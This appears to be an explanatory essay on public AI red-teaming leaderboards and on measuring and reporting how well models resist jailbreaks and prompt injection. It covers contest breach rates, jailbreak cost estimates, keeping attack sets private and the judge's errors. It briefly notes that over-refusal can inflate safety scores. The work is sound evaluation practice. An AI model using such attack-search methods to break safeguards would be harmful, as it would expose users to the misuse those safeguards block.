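Public testing programmes differ in what their scores mean and how they stay current. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from the firm's private benchmarks and public contests. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what it costs to break a model. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, launched the Safety Index, which combines several tests into one score.

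| Programme | Main score | Source of the attacks | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Benchmarks by its researchers, using attacks from public contests | New contests and benchmark versions |
| FAR.AI | Dollars needed to find a jailbreak that works across a domain | Combinations of mostly public building blocks | Tests new models as they appear and revises the method periodically |
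| Artificial Analysis | Balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Plans subtler harms and stronger attacks |

Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024, about one every six weeks. In the November 2026 contest, 5.7 million attempts produced 157,308 breaches, a rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A contest like this is good for comparing models tested in the same contest, but a fall in the rate from one contest to the next could come from harder scenarios or less skilled participants.

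An attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time on the firm's chemical-weapons benchmark, so an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success.

The rules of a contest affect which attacks it collects. On Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which ranks participants in the 2025 agent contest, each person gets credit only once for making a given model misbehave in a given way. This rule discourages people from repeating an easy success, but it also gives them no reason to look for a second technique that causes the same misbehavior.

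Gray Swan also sells private testing to model developers, as it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, and gives these customers transcripts and raw attempt data. Readers need to know which developers have seen attacks like those in the benchmarks, although the private testing doesn't make Gray Swan's public results wrong.

FAR.AI's cost estimate is roughly a product:

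cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about 100. They also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one jailbreak are harder to find by chance than ten different ones. The result depends on how the attacker works. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median cost across five domains is $393 with the eight-request check and $3,300 without it. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

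When no candidate works, the estimate becomes a lower limit based on the rule of three. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same limit, $14,200, in every domain, so the limit can't be used to tell which is harder to break. It depends largely on how much testing FAR.AI did, and would rise if more attacks failed. It applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and method, which leave out adaptive attacks.

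Artificial Analysis includes answers to harmless requests in its index score because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The combined score is useful to someone choosing a model, but it is a poor measure of security by itself, since a model can improve it by answering more harmless requests without resisting any more attacks. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services but tests open models without safety filters. Part of any gap between the two groups may therefore come from filters that a company could add to an open model.

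### Renewing the set without losing the comparison

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to "constantly evolve and adapt" because attackers do. How often to update a set depends on how fast the attacks change. The detector trained on one month of jailbreaks in 2023 still caught most jailbreaks nine months later, but attackers got around Microsoft's SharePoint patches within ten days. A reasonable plan is to replace a quarter of the private attacks every three months and add any important new technique immediately. The tester should also update the set when the system gains a tool or when nearly every model scores close to zero.

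A set of attacks stays useful for longer if testers keep it private, because developers can train on public attacks, even by accident when they collect text from the web. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. But the developer of a hosted model receives every prompt that testers send to the model, so even private attacks become less secret with use. Testers should get a written promise that the developer will not train on these prompts.

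Testers can also check for leakage by holding some attacks back, as the Arena's organisers do. Suppose a tester writes 400 attacks and splits them at random into two halves, keeping all versions of any one trick in the same half. The tester uses one half for a year and holds back the other. If a new model then fails on 1% of the used half and 6% of the held-back half, the model or a filter has probably learnt the used attacks. Running the held-back attacks exposes them, so each check needs a new set.

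Outsiders cannot check the quality of attacks that are kept secret. Timm and colleagues publish a redacted report and offer the full version to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established researchers. Testers can also publish attacks when they retire them, if the text is safe to release.

When a tester replaces attacks, a model's score may fall only because the new attacks are weaker. The simplest remedy is to run the old model on the new version of the set. If the old model is no longer available, the tester can use attacks that appear in both versions, much as exam boards reuse some questions to compare one year's paper with another's.

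For example, an old model fails on 10% of version 1, including 10% of 400 attacks that the tester keeps for version 2. Version 2 adds 600 new attacks. A new model fails on 5% of the shared attacks and 8% of the new ones, or 6.8% overall. The drop from 10% to 6.8% looks modest. To estimate how the old model would have done on the new attacks, the tester can assume that the gap between the models, in log-odds, is the same for both groups:

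logit(old model, new attacks) = logit(new model, new attacks) + logit(old model, shared attacks) − logit(new model, shared attacks)

This gives 15.5% for the old model on the new attacks, and about 13% on all of version 2. The new model has therefore roughly halved the rate, and the new attacks were stronger than the old ones.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the shared attacks. Here the comparison is between 40 successes and 20, so the real gap could be from about one to nine percentage points. Leakage would also distort the estimate. If the new model had trained on the shared attacks and would otherwise have failed on 8% of them, the correct estimate for the old model on the new attacks would be 10%, and most of the improvement would disappear. The shared attacks therefore need as much protection from leakage as the rest.

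If the tester replaces a quarter of the attacks every three months, versions of the set a year apart share no attacks. The tester can still compare them through the versions in between, but each step adds error, so it is worth keeping a few private attacks for longer.

### Writing up a result

A good test can still lead to a misleading summary. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is mostly careful. It calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and mentions that the testers held some attacks back. But it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one domain, and Timm and colleagues found none that worked reliably in biology.

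A fuller report makes such slips easier to spot. Suppose a company tests a new email assistant from 5 to 16 October 2026, with the filters it will have on release:

| Attacks | First worked on | Date of attacks | Attempts | Successes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, observed | Six models from several developers | 2023–2025 | 1,200 attacks, once each | 2 (0.2%) | $100 |
| Recent and private, observed | Four models from other developers | June–August 2026 | 400 attacks, once each | 12 (3%) | $50 |
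| Search starting from past attacks | Written for this test | October 2026 | 40 scenarios, up to 200 tries each | 6 scenarios | $1,500 |
| Search starting from theory | Written for this test | October 2026 | The same 40 scenarios, up to 200 tries each | 9 scenarios | $1,500 |
| Ten skilled people | Written for this test | October 2026 | The same 40 scenarios, 2,400 tries in total | 14 scenarios | $20,000 |

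The two searches broke 11 scenarios, and the people broke six more, for a total of 17. The company ran the fixed attacks on its previous assistant too, and 10 of the old attacks and 48 of the private ones worked. Both assistants finished 94% of ordinary tasks, so the new one did not become safer by refusing ordinary tasks. The company did not test images, attacks split across several emails, languages other than English, or notes that the assistant saves for later conversations.

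The report should also cover the judge's errors. People read all 14 successes among the fixed attacks and confirmed them. They also read 200 of the 1,586 failures and found one success that the judge had missed. At that rate, the judge would have missed about eight successes among all the failures, so the true number of successes may be closer to 22 than 14.

It would be an overstatement to conclude that the assistant "blocks 99% of attacks". That figure comes from the 1,600 fixed attacks, of which 14 worked, but three quarters of the 1,600 were old and the assistant faced each attack only once. The company could have raised the figure to 99.7% by adding another 10,000 old attacks of the same kind. The 99% also leaves out the 17 scenarios that the searches and the people broke.

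The results justify a longer statement: "Nearly all the old attacks we tried still fail. Recent attacks from other models worked about a quarter as often as on our previous assistant. Attackers who could adapt and retry succeeded in 17 of 40 scenarios, so the assistant should ask the user before it sends private information. We did not test images, split attacks, other languages or saved notes, and we cannot say how often real attacks will succeed."
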